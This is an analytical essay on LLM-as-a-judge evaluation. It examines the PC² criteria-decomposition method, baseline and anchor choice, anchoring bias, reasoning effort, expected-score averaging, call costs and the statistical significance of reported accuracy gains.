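Shi and colleagues tested whether references from a weaker model help two pairwise judges. Qwen2.5 7B was right 71.0% of the time without a reference, 73.1% with one from Tulu 2 7B, an older model of the same size, and 73.5% with one from GPT-4o. For the stronger judge, Llama 3.1 70B, the Tulu reference raised accuracy only from 83.2% to 83.4%, while GPT-4o's raised it to 85.6%. An ordinary answer can therefore help a weak judge, which is mildly encouraging for baselines, though the prompt presented these answers as correct.

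References also raised agreement between pairs of the 11 open judge models, from 76.6% of pairwise verdicts to 81.4%. A baseline should have a similar effect if it gives judges a common standard, but a shared reference can also make judges agree by causing them to make the same mistakes.

### Why a middling answer may work best

Benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval save money by comparing every model with one fixed model, called the anchor, instead of comparing all pairs. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of anchor matters. They had five judge models compare every pair of 22 models' answers to each of the 750 queries in Arena-Hard v2.0, which produced 866,250 verdicts. They then used each model in turn as the anchor and ranked the models using only the comparisons with that anchor.

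They measured the quality of each ranking with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge and Gemma 3 27B as anchor, the ranking had a τ of 0.957 with the ranking from all comparisons, which means that the two ordered about 5 of the 231 pairs of models differently. With o3, the strongest of the 22 models, as anchor, τ was 0.818 and about 21 pairs differed. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, was almost as bad an anchor as o3 (τ of 0.827). The best anchors came from the middle of the ranking.

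Strong and weak anchors fail for the same reason. On about 500 of the 750 queries, o3 beat every other model, and a query on which everyone loses can't show which of the losers is better. If a share p of the models beats the anchor on a query and the rest lose to it, two models drawn at random get different verdicts with a probability of about

2p(1 − p)

The chance that two models get different verdicts against the anchor is 50% when half of the models beat it, but only 18% when one in ten does. The judges in this study could also call a win slight or clear, which separated more pairs of models. Even so, two models' verdicts differed only 45% of the time when o3 was the anchor, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the most informative anchor.

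The wasted comparisons make a benchmark effectively smaller. If one model wins 55% of the queries on which two models' verdicts differ, detecting its advantage with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes 617 such queries. Getting that many requires 1,372 queries in total with o3 as the anchor, or 1,012 with o3 Mini, but Arena-Hard has only 750.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. When judges compared all pairs, the best judge's ranking had a τ of 0.514 with Chatbot Arena's human ranking and the worst judge's had 0.333, a gap of 0.18. The gap between the best and worst anchor was 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of anchors, because the best and worst of 22 anchors tend to lie further apart than the best and worst of five judges. But the standard deviations are also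 similar, at 0.057 across anchors with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and about 0.07 across judges.

Agreement with human rankings followed the pattern less closely. Qwen3 235B was the third-worst anchor for reproducing the all-pairs ranking but the second-best for matching the human ranking. With only 22 models and a typical τ near 0.5, the order of individual anchors could easily change by chance.

All of these comparisons were pairwise, so applying the result to PC² is an inference. The problem should be milder there because the judge scores each criterion instead of giving one verdict. Two candidates that are both worse than a strong baseline overall can still receive different totals. But on any one criterion, a baseline that is better than every candidate pushes all their scores towards 1, as in the clarity example, and the three-level scale then leaves little room to distinguish them.

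If the inference is right, Wang and colleagues chose a good baseline in GPT-4o, which ranks ninth of the 21 models on the SCAN leaderboard and sixth of 17 on the Feedbacker leaderboard. None of the studies discussed here varies the quality of the baseline in a pointwise judge.

### Showing the judge the baseline's scores

PC² puts both the baseline and its evaluation in the prompt, so the baseline resembles a scored calibration example. The judge can see from the scores how the standard was applied last time. Those scores could also bias the new ones towards them, just as an irrelevant number can influence human estimates.

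Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested a related effect in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They used 192,000 calls to have eight judge models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. The judge saw either no history, a note that the text was a revision, or a note with an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew that previous score at random from below 4, the threshold for accepting a text, so it carried no information about quality.

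Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with the full note than with no history. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, the judge in the SCAN version of PC². Llama 3.1 8B's scores barely changed. Small score changes had large effects near the acceptance threshold, and Claude accepted texts 22 percentage points less often. In a more limited test of remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the note reduced the overall effect.

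This doesn't show that the baseline's evaluation harms PC². The random score was for the same text the judge was about to grade, and it implied that the text had already failed. The output probabilities of selected models also suggested that adding the note mattered more than the score in it. In PC², the scores are real and belong to a different answer, and nothing in the prompt suggests that anyone has rejected the candidate.

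A uniform shift would do little damage anyway. Every response to a query faces the same baseline evaluation, so if it lowers all their scores by the same amount, their order stays the same. Two other effects would be more serious:

- **Compression.** If the baseline's scores pull each candidate's score towards them, the gaps between candidates shrink. On a three-level scale, a small gap can turn into a tie.
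- **Inherited errors.** If the judge failed to notice that the baseline's explanation of the moon was wrong and gave it a 3 for correctness, a candidate with the same mistake will probably get a 3 too.

Kapetanovic and colleagues found something like an inherited error in a separate test on a company's human-labeled classification data. A wrong earlier label in the prompt prevented 48% of error corrections and changed 10.2% of correct judgments to the wrong label.

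Since PC² supplies the baseline and its evaluation together, its results don't show whether the evaluation helps. A developer can find out by scoring a sample of responses with and without the evaluation. A stricter test is to randomly change a few of the baseline's scores while keeping its text. If the candidates' scores follow the altered scores, the judge is copying the baseline's scores more than it is comparing the responses, and the developer should remove the evaluation. The prompt must then clearly define the middle score, because the judge no longer has the baseline's scores to start from.

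### Choosing, checking and replacing a baseline

The best source for a baseline depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A team testing whether a new model improves on its predecessor can use the predecessor's answers. For a leaderboard, a model expected to perform near the middle of those being compared is a better choice. A leaderboard of only the strongest models therefore needs a strong baseline.

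A small pilot can rule out bad baselines. In the pairwise setting, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used just ten queries to estimate how often each anchor separated two models. With eight or more models, the estimates correlated above 0.91 with the full results and consistently placed the strongest and weakest models among the three least informative anchors. For PC², one can do the same by scoring eight models' answers to ten queries against each possible baseline and counting how often two models get different scores on the same criterion. This takes 80 calls per baseline, plus 20 to write and evaluate the baseline answers. A baseline is probably too strong if nearly all the scores are 1, and too weak if nearly all are 3.

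Different scores are useful only if they reflect real differences between responses, and a judge that scored at random would easily pass a check for different scores. Scoring some responses twice shows how much of the variation is noise. Comparing the scores with human labels is a better test where those labels exist.

Even a well-chosen baseline model will sometimes refuse a harmless request, stop mid-sentence or misread the question, which makes every candidate look good by comparison. A developer can find most of these answers by sorting the baseline evaluations by total score and reading the lowest ones. A random sample is also worth reading, especially in mathematics and coding, because errors the judge missed won't show up among the lowest scores.

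Using several baselines per query would make scores less dependent on one odd answer, but it would multiply the cost. The closest evidence comes from Shi and colleagues' pairwise tests, where voting over three references from different models raised accuracy from 81.4% to 82.2%, and accuracy with five was 82.3%. Replacing faulty baselines is probably a better use of the money.

Once the baseline is final, the developer should store its text and evaluation with the rubric. Asking the same model again would produce a different answer, and the standard would change with it.

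As newer models join a leaderboard, a baseline that was once in the middle becomes weak by comparison. More scores reach 3, and the best models become hard to tell apart. Replacing the baseline means scoring every response again, though the rubrics can be kept if they still separate the models.

Changing the baseline requires rescoring the models rather than adding a constant to their old totals. The new baseline may be harder to beat on correctness and easier to beat on style, so the totals will change by different amounts for different models. Before the full run, a developer can score a few models on a sample of queries against both baselines. The replacement is worth making if the models' order stays the same and the new baseline produces fewer scores of 3.

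## Choosing the judge model and its reasoning budget

Wang and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1 as the judge in most of their experiments. It is a reasoning LLM, trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before its final answer. They also tried three other judges on SCAN-HPD to see whether PC² depends on DeepSeek-R1. The figures are preference accuracies in per cent, from the SCAN version.

| Judge | Naive pointwise scoring | Full PC² | Gain in points |
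|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.9 | 69.6 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.8 | 65.4 | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.6 | 74.5 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 11 |

GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning LLM, was more accurate than DeepSeek-R1 with both methods. With only 636 pairs, its 2.4-point lead with PC² is too small to settle which judge is better, but its 11-point gain from PC² shows that the method works without a reasoning LLM. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B can each run with or without extended reasoning, and the description of the set-up omits the mode, so their results don't show whether extended reasoning helps.

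The method mattered more than the model in this small group of judges. Qwen3-32B was the weakest judge, but with PC² it beat the best naive judge by 4 points. The gap between judges stayed at about 9 points with PC². In the PC² formula, one model both writes the rubric and applies it, so the better judges may have written better criteria, scored more accurately, or both.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin et al., 2026) tests the scoring step alone. A judge reads an instruction, a response and one criterion that people wrote or checked, and decides whether the response meets it. On the 1,452 hard items, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, three reasoning LLMs scored highest: o3 with 84.8%, Gemini 3 Pro with 83.0% and DeepSeek-R1 with 73.6%. GPT-4.1 scored 63.1% and GPT-4o 56.0%. The results for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 probably overstate the advantage of reasoning LLMs, because these two models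 also produced the labels as arbitrators, and an item entered the hard set only if they agreed on the answer. The advantage is probably still real, since Gemini 3 Pro did not arbitrate and scored almost as high as o3.

### The same judge with and without reasoning

Comparing different models mixes the effect of reasoning with those of size and training. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, avoided this by switching reasoning on and off in three small Qwen3 models. The judges picked the better of two responses from the original RewardBench, and saw every pair in both orders. The researchers also tried to help the non-reasoning judges in other ways, such as adding a rubric or a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the accuracies in per cent were:

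| Set-up | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Average | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Three attempts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven labelled examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
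| Reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Reasoning improved accuracy more than twice as much as the rubric did, mostly on Chat Hard and the reasoning tasks. The rubric was better on safety, by 7.6 points. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety depends on a policy, and their rubric spelled out what a correct refusal looks like. A judge can't work out someone else's policy by reasoning alone. The rubric lowered the smallest model's safety accuracy from 47.8% to 44.0%, although Jayarao and colleagues describe its advantage as consistent across model sizes.

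These rubrics covered a whole category of queries, so the results are weak evidence about query-specific criteria. The comparison also leaves out a reasoning judge with a rubric, the combination PC² uses with DeepSeek-R1. The rubric helped most on safety, where reasoning helped little, so the two may well complement each other.

Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge harder to mislead. When another model padded out the worse response, the judge's consistency was 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without. With an added note that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, consistency was 91.8% with reasoning and 86.6% without.

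The compute figures understate how long a developer may have to wait, because a model writes its reasoning one token at a time. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B wrote a median of 3,319 reasoning tokens per judgment and took 117 seconds on a laptop GPU. It scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, the same as GPT-5.6 with no reasoning.

Whether reasoning is worth the extra time depends on the queries. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3 judges of up to 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning on three test sets. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes did harm, in some cases because the reasoning led the judge to irrelevant considerations. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges of text and images on specific criteria, small models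 gained more from reasoning than large ones.

### When more reasoning stops helping

Many recent models have a setting for how much they reason. Moving from no reasoning to some can help a lot, as shown above, but raising the effort further often only increases the cost. Rao and Callison-Burch reran their three inexpensive rubric judges at high effort, and no judge's overall accuracy changed by more than 0.5 points. Compared with medium effort, the cost rose by 25% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 33% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 108% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

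*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) has a similar result on a task where one would expect reasoning to help. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the reference grades on 84% of 200 proofs at its default setting, for $7.07. At the high setting it used about four times as much reasoning and cost $28.61, but agreement was still 84%. In contrast, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting. So the default is a reasonable place to start, but a developer should test a model at more than one setting before reducing its effort to save money.

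*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found no difference in accuracy between low and medium reasoning effort across ten reasoning models. However, the judges were given the correct answer and averaged 96.5% accuracy, so there was little room for reasoning to improve it.

A judge's leniency is the share of its errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer. In one study, changing the judge model shifted leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, even between judges with similar accuracy. A leaderboard that switches judges halfway could therefore favour the models scored by the more lenient judge, so a new judge should rescore every model.

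### Averaging over the scores a judge might give

A language model assigns a probability to every score it could write next, and normally only the most likely one counts. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used the average instead. If p(k) is the probability of score k,

expected score = Σ_k k × p(k)

Suppose a judge gives one response a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. The usual method of taking the most likely score gives both a 7, but their expected scores are 7.4 and 6.6.

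The researchers tested four judges on the original RewardBench and on MT-Bench, with and without a brief written explanation before the score. The average beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. For pointwise scoring from 1 to 9 on RewardBench, with ties counted as half right, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Judge | Explanation, most likely score | Explanation, average | No explanation, most likely score | No explanation, average |
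|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

When GPT-4o scored without an explanation, nearly all of its gain from averaging came from breaking ties. Its most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the right response had the higher average in 72% of those. A coin toss would have been right in 50%, so breaking the ties added 0.17 × 22, or 3.7 points, of the 4.0-point gain.

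All four judges were most accurate when they wrote no explanation and each one's score was the average of its probability distribution over possible scores. Writing an explanation first narrows that distribution. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation fell from 10% of the scale to 4%. Once the judge has written that an answer is good but incomplete, a 7 may be almost certain, and the average no longer reflects any leaning towards a 6 or an 8.

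This doesn't contradict the Qwen3 results, because none of the four judges is a reasoning LLM, and a chat model's short explanation is very different from thousands of tokens of trained reasoning. Explanations also mattered more when a small judge had to pick a winner. Without an explanation, Prometheus 2's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, even when using the average.

The same idea would fit PC² easily. A program would take the expected score on each criterion and then apply the weights:

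S = Σ_i w_i × Σ_k k × p_i(k)

Nobody seems to have tried this with PC², and I expect a smaller gain than in the table because weighted sums already tie less often. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which not every provider offers.

### DeepSeek-GRM and repeated judgments

A developer who can't get the probabilities can run the judge several times and add up the scores. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge trained to benefit from this. It is built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It reads a query and one or more responses, writes principles (the paper's term for criteria), criticises each response against them, and scores each response from 1 to 10.

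Training has two stages. In the first, the model judges labelled examples several times, and the researchers fine-tune it on the judgments that match the labels, leaving out queries it always gets right. The second stage is reinforcement learning. When a query has several responses, the model receives a reward of +1 if it scores the labelled best response above all the others, and −1 otherwise. Good principles receive no separate reward, so the model learns to write whichever principles lead it to the correct choice.

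When judging, the model repeats the whole process with the responses in a new order, usually writing different principles each time, and a program sums the scores. Eight rounds give totals from 8 to 80, which makes ties rarer. A second trained model can discard the half of the judgments that look least reliable. The accuracies below are averages over RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE.

| Judge | 1 judgment | 8 judgments | 32 judgments |
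|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B as an ordinary LLM judge | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with the filter | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first eight judgments. The ordinary judge gained only 0.6 points from them, and RubricBench found no clear benefit from sampling more self-written rubrics, so repeated sampling seems to help mainly after training. Without the principles, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy with eight judgments fell from 70.6% to 68.0%.

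Untrained models get less from their own principles. On RewardBench's Chat Hard pairs, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. Keeping only the principles that had led to the right verdict raised the score to 77.8%. That filter requires the answer to each test item, so the result only indicates how much better principles might help.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 on 300 RewardBench examples. It did worse than a 236-billion-parameter model that had completed only the first stage of their training, and they conclude that long reasoning helps little with general-purpose judging. The sample is small and the two models differ in much more than reasoning, so I would put more weight on the Qwen3 comparisons.

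DeepSeek-GRM can't simply replace the judge in PC². It normally reads the candidate responses side by side, then writes new principles each time it scores them, whereas a leaderboard needs the same rubric for every entrant. A developer can still use its repeated scoring while keeping the rubric fixed.

### Cheap improvements compared

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) compared several additions to a pointwise judge on 1,753 RewardBench 2 queries with four responses each. They switched reasoning off and counted any tie for the top score as wrong. A cost of 1.0 means one GPT-5.4 call per response.

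| Technique | Accuracy (%) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score | 71.7 | 1.0 |
| One score, with a criterion | 74.7 | 1.1 |
| Average of eight scores | 81.5 | 5.0 |
| Eight scores, with a criterion | 83.6 | 5.3 |
| Eight scores, with a scored example | 81.7 | 5.6 |
| Eight scores, with a criterion and a scored example | 82.6 | 6.8 |
| Blend of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini scores | 80.2 | 6.1 |
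| GPT-5.4 mini, eight scores, with a criterion | 81.5 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight scores, with a criterion | 85.8 | 1.3 |

Each category had one fixed sentence as its criterion, such as an instruction to focus on valid mathematical reasoning. Adding this sentence cost almost nothing and helped most in mathematics, where accuracy rose by 12 points with a single score. Query-specific criteria might help more, but this study doesn't test them.

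**Repeated scoring.** Averaging eight scores gave the largest gain, and averaging three gave about two-thirds of it. The strict tie rule exaggerates the benefit. With one score, 20.4% of queries ended in a tie, compared with 4.5% after averaging. If every single-score tie had been between the right response and one other, breaking the ties at random would have added about 10 points, as much as averaging did. The true effect of ties must be smaller, since some won't have included the right response.

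Scored calibration examples show the judge a response to a different query together with its score, to help it use the scale consistently. When the judge scored each response once, an example added 0.7 to 2.1 points, and a bad response worked slightly better than a good one. An example from an unrelated category helped as much as one from the same category, so the judge seems to learn about the scale and not the subject. After averaging eight scores, the examples made no real difference. The baseline answer in PC² may keep more of its benefit after averaging because it answers the same query, but that case wasn't tested.

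Scoring with a small model first and calling the large one when the small model's scores vary wasn't worthwhile. Variation was only a weak sign of error, and rescoring one or two of four responses rarely changes the winner. One version of this method reached 74.9% at a relative cost of 1.6, while GPT-5.4 mini with eight scores reached 79.2% at 1.2.

The small models are the most attractive option in the table. When both models were given a criterion and their eight scores were averaged, Claude Haiku 4.5 beat GPT-5.4 at about a quarter of the cost. Lail and Markham point out that reasoning also makes scores steadier, so it could replace some of the averaging. A reasoning judge may therefore gain less from averaging eight scores, and each score would cost more.

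### Counting the calls

For each query, PC² needs three auxiliary answers, one baseline answer, one call to write the rubric, one to evaluate the baseline, and one to score each of n models. That makes

3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + n = n + 6

calls, not counting the responses under evaluation, which every method needs. A chat model that weights the criteria in a separate call needs one more. Comparing all pairs takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, or twice that in both orders.

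| Models | PC² | All pairs, one order | All pairs, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 15 | 30 |
| 20 | 26 | 190 | 380 |
| 50 | 56 | 1,225 | 2,450 |

PC² needs fewer calls than pairwise judging when comparing six or more models, or four or more if pairwise judging evaluates each pair in both orders. With two or three models, pairwise judging needs fewer calls and is usually more accurate.

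However, Arena-Hard compares each model with a fixed anchor, which for 20 models takes only 21 calls, including one to generate the anchor's answer, or 41 if each pair is judged in both orders. PC² saves little or nothing compared with that method, so the reason to use it has to be its accuracy or the detail in its scores.

Scoring takes 20 of the 26 calls for 20 models, so it accounts for most of the cost of a reasoning judge. A developer could instead have a reasoning LLM write the rubric and evaluate the baseline, and have a cheaper model score the responses, provided that both interpret the criteria the same way. Scoring each response three times with the cheaper model would bring the total to 66 calls, still about a third of the number needed to compare all pairs in one order.

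### Judges released since mid-2026

The judges Wang and colleagues tested all date from the first half of 2025, and no published study seems to test PC² with a judge released in the second half of 2026. A stronger judge might need less help from criteria, or it might write better ones. In RubricBench, human rubrics helped the best judges nearly as much as the weakest, which gives some reason to expect that good criteria will stay useful.

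Rao and Callison-Burch ran the closest test with newer judges. Their test has no pre-comparison or baseline answer, but it includes a new kind of judge, decision models such as Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which write no text and return only a probability for each permitted answer. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

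Decision models also make expected scores easy to compute. On seven sets with graded criteria, Jev's expected level was significantly better than its most likely level on four and never significantly worse. The Decider's expected level was better on two sets and worse on two, so using the expected level is not a safe default for every judge.

A second judge did not reliably catch the first one's mistakes. When Jev was confidently wrong on a graded criterion, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Taking the median verdict of several judges never significantly improved on the most accurate single judge.

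## How much accuracy criteria decomposition adds

The PC² papers test the method with parts removed to estimate what each removed part contributes. Wang and colleagues used QwQ-32B, a small reasoning LLM, as the judge in the Feedbacker version and DeepSeek-R1 in the SCAN version. Both versions use 636 human-labelled pairs, apparently the same set under a new name. The figures are preference accuracies in per cent, and each gain is the difference from the row above.

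| Method | Feedbacker, QwQ-32B | Gain | SCAN, DeepSeek-R1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pointwise scoring | 61.2 | – | 56.9 | – |
| Direct decomposition | 66.9 | +5.7 | 61.3 | +4.4 |
| Pre-comparison, one model | 67.9 | +1.0 | 59.7 | −1.6 |
| Pre-comparison, three models | 74.5 | +6.6 | 64.7 | +4.9 |
| Full PC², with a baseline answer | 83.2 | +8.7 | 69.6 | +5.0 |
| *Naive scoring with a baseline answer* | 65.3 | – | not run | – |
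| *Pairwise judging* | 81.8 | – | not run | – |

Both judges gained accuracy from criteria written from the query alone (direct decomposition), from switching to sample answers by three different models, and from the baseline answer, but they gained little from comparing three answers by the same model. Direct decomposition provided about a quarter of the total gain with QwQ-32B (5.7 of 22.0 points) and about a third with DeepSeek-R1 (4.4 of 12.7). The rest came from showing the judge other answers, either while it wrote the criteria or while it scored.

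The baseline answer added 4.1 points to naive scoring but 8.7 to a judge that already had good criteria, so its share of the gain depends on when it is added. Neither version tests direct decomposition with a baseline answer. That test would show whether pre-comparison still helps when the judge can already see another answer. The setup would also need three fewer sample answers per query.

The direction of the gains replicates better than their size. Full PC² is 13.6 points less accurate with DeepSeek-R1 than with the much smaller QwQ-32B, and the later paper doesn't explain the drop. None of the four judges in the SCAN version gets above 74.5%, so developers can expect accuracy closer to 70–75% than to 83%. PC²'s lead over pairwise judging in the Feedbacker version is only 1.4 points, or nine of 636 pairs, though that version describes PC² as more accurate.

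### Gains by domain

Only the Feedbacker version breaks these results down by domain. The published fractions imply the numbers of pairs in brackets.

| Domain (pairs) | Naive | Direct decomposition | Pre-comparison, three models | Full PC² | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (185) | 58.4 | 63.8 | 73.5 | 78.9 | 80.0 |
| Coding (125) | 69.6 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 87.2 | 81.6 |
| Reasoning (116) | 52.6 | 62.1 | 73.3 | 87.1 | 76.7 |
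| Knowledge (109) | 52.3 | 63.9 | 72.5 | 82.6 | 87.2 |
| Roleplay (53) | 73.6 | 73.6 | 84.9 | 79.2 | 83.0 |
| Mathematics (48) | 77.1 | 79.2 | 75.0 | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Nearly all of the benefit of direct decomposition comes from the writing, knowledge and reasoning domains. In the other three domains, where naive scoring was already correct about 70% of the time or more, direct decomposition added two correct pairs in total.

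Naive scoring was barely better than chance on knowledge and reasoning, where a baseline answer alone helped more than criteria did. The baseline raised accuracy to 68.8% on knowledge and 64.7% on reasoning, but lowered it from 73.6% to 60.4% on roleplay. Adding it to PC² had a similar effect, raising accuracy by 10 to 14 points on coding, reasoning, knowledge and mathematics and by 5 on writing, but lowering it by 6 on roleplay. GPT-4o's answer to a coding problem gives the judge a second solution to check against, but its version of a pirate's speech is much less useful because another good speech may look nothing like it. These subsets are small, though, and the 6-point roleplay loss is only three pairs.

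### A paired test of the first step

Whether direct decomposition really helps DeepSeek-R1 depends on how often it and naive scoring disagree about which pairs they get right. Let b be the number of pairs that only direct decomposition gets right, and c the number that only naive scoring gets right. McNemar's test, the standard test for this kind of paired data, uses

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The gain of 4.4 points fixes b − c at about 28 pairs. The paper doesn't report b + c, so the table tries several values.

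| Share of pairs where only one method is right | b + c | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 127 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 190 | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 254 | 1.8 | 0.08 |
| 48% | 308 | 1.6 | 0.11 |

The last row shows the share of disputed pairs expected if the two methods' errors were unrelated. The real share is probably lower, since the same model judges the same responses and some pairs are hard for both methods. If 30% of pairs were disputed, direct decomposition would win 109 of the 190 and naive scoring 81, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Above about 32%, the gain would not be significant.

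For the other steps, the same calculation gives a 95% margin of about 4.3 points on the difference between any two rows, assuming exactly one of the two methods is right on 30% of pairs. The effect of one-model pre-comparison is well within that margin for both judges. The gains from three-model pre-comparison and from the baseline are outside it for both, though only slightly with DeepSeek-R1. The full 12.7-point gain is far outside it.

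QwQ-32B gained 5.7 points from direct decomposition, which makes it more likely that the effect is real, although the two results aren't fully independent if they come from the same pairs. An effect of 4 to 6 points is also close to the 2 to 4 points that most judges gained from self-written rubrics on RubricBench.

### How much of the gain could be ties

With the naive prompt, which Wang and colleagues took from MT-Bench, the judge gives each response a score from 1 to 10. PC²'s weighted totals should tie less often than these scores, so if ties count as errors, some of the gain comes from fewer ties rather than better judgment.

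Neither version gives a rule for ties, but the numbers in the Feedbacker version narrow the possibilities. The naive accuracy is exactly 389 of 636 pairs, and the result in every domain is also a whole number of pairs. Dropping ties would have reduced the total, and counting them as half right would probably have left a half pair in some domains. Counting ties as wrong fits these figures and would explain how a capable reasoning model scored 52% on knowledge questions. Breaking ties at random, or always in favour of the first response, also fits the whole numbers.

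If ties counted as errors, the gain from the first step, from naive scoring to direct decomposition, is doubtful. Counting ties as half right would erase DeepSeek-R1's 4.4-point gain if naive scoring's tie rate was 8.8 percentage points higher than direct decomposition's. A gap that large is quite possible, since Girrbach and colleagues found a 27.1% tie rate for Llama 3 70B on a ten-point scale.

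Ties can't explain all of full PC²'s advantage over naive scoring, however. With QwQ-32B, naive scoring failed on 38.8% of the pairs. Even if all of those were ties, giving half credit for each would raise its accuracy only to 80.6%, below the 83.2% of full PC². Ties also probably don't explain the gain from three-model pre-comparison, because direct decomposition and both kinds of pre-comparison use nearly the same instructions and the same kind of weighted total. A baseline could even increase ties, since two responses that are both about as good as the baseline on a criterion will get the same score for it. Ties therefore mostly affect the comparison between naive scoring and direct decomposition, which is the only one that isolates the effect of having criteria.

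It would help to publish the tie rate for each method. It would also help to average several naive scores for each response, as Lail and Markham did, and see how much of the gap remains when naive scoring has a finer scale. Both checks take little work.

### The missing control

Direct decomposition gives the judge a list of what matters for the query and makes it score each item separately before adding up the scores. Either change could explain the gain in accuracy.

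The missing control is a judge that receives the same criteria and weights but returns one overall score. If a user asks for a packing list for a week's camping with a toddler, the criteria might include nappies, sun cream and a way to keep milk cold. A judge that reads these weighted criteria and then gives the answer a 6 out of 10 has the same information as a PC² judge. If the two were equally accurate, a developer could keep the criteria but skip scoring each one and combining the scores, although the separate scores would still be useful for finding out what went wrong.

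Neither PC² paper has this condition. Lail and Markham gained 3 points from a one-sentence criterion, which suggests that the information alone helps, but their criteria weren't specific to the query.

### PC² on RMB and RewardBench 2

Wang and colleagues also tested PC² on two public sets. The Feedbacker version uses pairs from the helpfulness half of RMB, and the SCAN version uses best-of-N lists from RMB and RewardBench 2. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

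| Test | Judge | Naive | PC² without a baseline | Full PC² | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMB, pairs | QwQ-32B | 62.0 | 73.5 | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| RMB, best-of-N | DeepSeek-R1 | 40.7 | – | 59.7 | – |
| RewardBench 2, best-of-N | DeepSeek-R1 | 55.5 | – | 58.7 | – |

On the RMB pairs, criteria from pre-comparison added 11.6 points and the baseline answer added only 0.4. The published fractions imply a sample of about 2,100 pairs, which is large enough to rule out a baseline gain near the 8.7 points on the smaller set. The baseline answer raised accuracy by 5.8 points on open questions but lowered it by 5.9 on brainstorming, where a good list of ideas may have nothing in common with GPT-4o's. It raised accuracy by 2.0 points on coding and lowered it by 2.0 on reasoning, so its large gains in those two domains on the human-labelled pairs don't carry over to RMB.

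The RMB results do not include direct decomposition, so the 11.6-point gain combines the effect of criteria with that of comparing sample answers. Gains were largest for reasoning (20 points) and brainstorming (19). Accuracy on code did not improve, at 76.4% with naive scoring and 76.0% with criteria.

GPT-4 labelled this set with a similar criteria-based method, which probably favours PC². This may also be why the baseline adds so little, since a judge with the right criteria already has most of the information that determined the label.

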